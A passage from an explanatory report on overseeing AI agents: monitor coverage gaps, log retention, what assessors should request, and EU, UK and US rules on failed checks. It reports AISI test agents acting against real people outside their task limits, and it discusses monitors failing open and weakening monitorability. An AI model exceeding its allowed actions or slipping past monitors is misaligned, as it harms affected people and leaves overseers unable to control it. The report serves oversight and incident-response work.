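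In this example, the harness deletes transcripts after 14 days, so those from the first four days are gone and the monitor model can check only 5,600 of the 7,200 calls. It gives 14 of them a score of 70 or more. Reviewers find that two of these changed the wrong customer's record, and they restore both records. For the other 1,600 calls, the database's change log still shows what changed but not why the agent changed it. The investigator can compare those changes with customers' requests, but the final report should state that nobody can reconstruct the agent's reasons, because saying only "We found no further evidence of harm" would be true but misleading.

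A larger failure may justify stopping more than one tool. In August 2026, AISI reported that agents in one of its own cyber tests had acted against real people, outside the limits of their task. According to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), the institute paused its highest-risk cyber tests and committed to making three changes before resuming them: tighter controls on internet access, live monitoring of tests, and a reassessment of test design. By 1 October it had made the changes and could resume most of its testing. Setting the conditions for a restart in advance makes it harder to resume just because the pause has become inconvenient.

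### What an outside assessor should ask for

monika_j and Hobbhahn (2026), in *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring*, propose that independent evaluators work inside an AI developer and test specific claims about its monitoring. The first claim is that monitors are running wherever the company uses its agents internally. Others are that the monitors would detect a rogue deployment and that they can be trusted. Coverage belongs first, because a good detection rate means little on a route with no monitor. The proposal deliberately leaves out isolation and blocking, so an assessor of blocking checks has to add fault tests.

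For the coding agent, an assessor could ask for:

- the inventory of routes, with a logged decision for each check that the operator says is there
- all check entries for a day that the assessor chooses, together with the package server's and database's own logs, so that the assessor can do the matching
- every exemption, with its owner, expiry date and number of uses
- every failed check in the past month, with what the harness did each time
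- the history of markers, including any that got through
- the file on the last gap, including what the operator could not reconstruct
- a live demonstration in which someone switches off a check on a test copy

The assessor should be suspicious of perfect records, because the company may not have looked for gaps or its log may not record failures. A check that is available 99.9 per cent of the time should fail on about 100 of every 100,000 calls. If a month's log of 100,000 calls shows no failures, the log probably doesn't record them.

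Even complete records don't show that the monitor model judges well. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) tracked the properties that make agents monitorable during AISI's pre-release tests of new models. Many of these properties were weakening, some faster than AISI had expected. A detection rate measured on last year's agent may therefore be too high for this year's, so the assessor should ask when the operator last measured it and with which models.

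### Binding duties in the European Union

The EU's AI Act imposes legal duties on "high-risk" systems, and whether a system is high-risk depends mainly on its purpose. The amended Act treats a system as having a safety function only if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety or property. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) excludes systems meant solely for user assistance, automation or convenience. An agent that screens job applicants would probably count as high-risk, while one that repairs software tests probably would not.

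The European Parliament and Council also postponed the duties, which now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III of the Act and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products under Annex I. Systems already on the market by the relevant date are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless.

Article 15 comes closest to addressing failed checks. The European Commission's *Article 15* requires high-risk systems to be "as resilient as possible regarding errors, faults or inconsistencies", and requires technical and organisational measures to achieve this. Providers may achieve robustness through redundancy, which "may include backup or fail-safe plans", so a fail-safe plan is optional. The article doesn't specify whether a failed check should stop the system, and "fail-safe" could describe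 either stopping it or letting it continue.

The duties on logs are more concrete. The European Commission's *Article 12* requires that a high-risk system be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. *Article 12* at artificialintelligenceact.eu adds that the log must capture events relevant to identifying risks and monitoring the system in use. A failed check seems to qualify, but the article doesn't mention the four states, and an operator could probably comply with a log that doesn't distinguish between them.

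According to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*, providers must keep the logs they control for at least six months unless other law, such as data protection law, provides otherwise. Six months can be too short, since Anthropic took about that long to discover the earliest of its security-test incidents.

Deployers, the organisations that use a system, have the same minimum for the logs they control. The European Commission's *Article 26* also requires them to monitor the system according to its instructions and to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. If they have reason to think that using it as instructed may present a risk, they must inform the provider or distributor and the authorities, and suspend its use. They must report a serious incident immediately, first to the provider. Discovering a large gap could trigger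 either duty, depending on what the unchecked actions did.

### Advice in the United Kingdom and the United States

AISI's publications create no legal duties. *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) states that AISI is not seeking to mandate requirements, though it hopes that best practice could later inform formal standards. AISI's primer also acknowledges that many monitoring techniques are new and that their effectiveness and limits are poorly understood.

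The most relevant American document is *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response*, published in October 2026 by the standards agency NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). It sets out ten voluntary practices for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks with little human supervision. The agencies say the practices may also apply to organisations that deploy such agents.

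Several of the ten match the routines above. Operators should monitor for unexpected activity, validate and secure the monitors themselves, keep and analyse evidence, and verify containment before letting an agent resume. After an incident, they should coordinate with affected parties, notify the government and share information publicly.

Under the document's definition, a "control incident" occurs only when an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise the operator's policies or controls. If the monitor model fails open for a weekend and the agent does nothing wrong, no control incident has occurred. An operator who investigates only control incidents would leave that fault in place until an agent did something harmful during an outage, so failed checks need their own threshold for investigation.

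NIST's other work on agents is at an earlier stage. It asked for public comments by March 2026 on topics including monitoring, logging and incident response, according to the law firm Pillsbury. In November, NIST (2026) released a draft that classifies attacks on AI agents and ways to reduce them, with comments open until 18 December. Operators can use the draft's terms to describe a fault, but the draft doesn't require them to find one. A customer can still make any of this advice binding by writing it into a contract.
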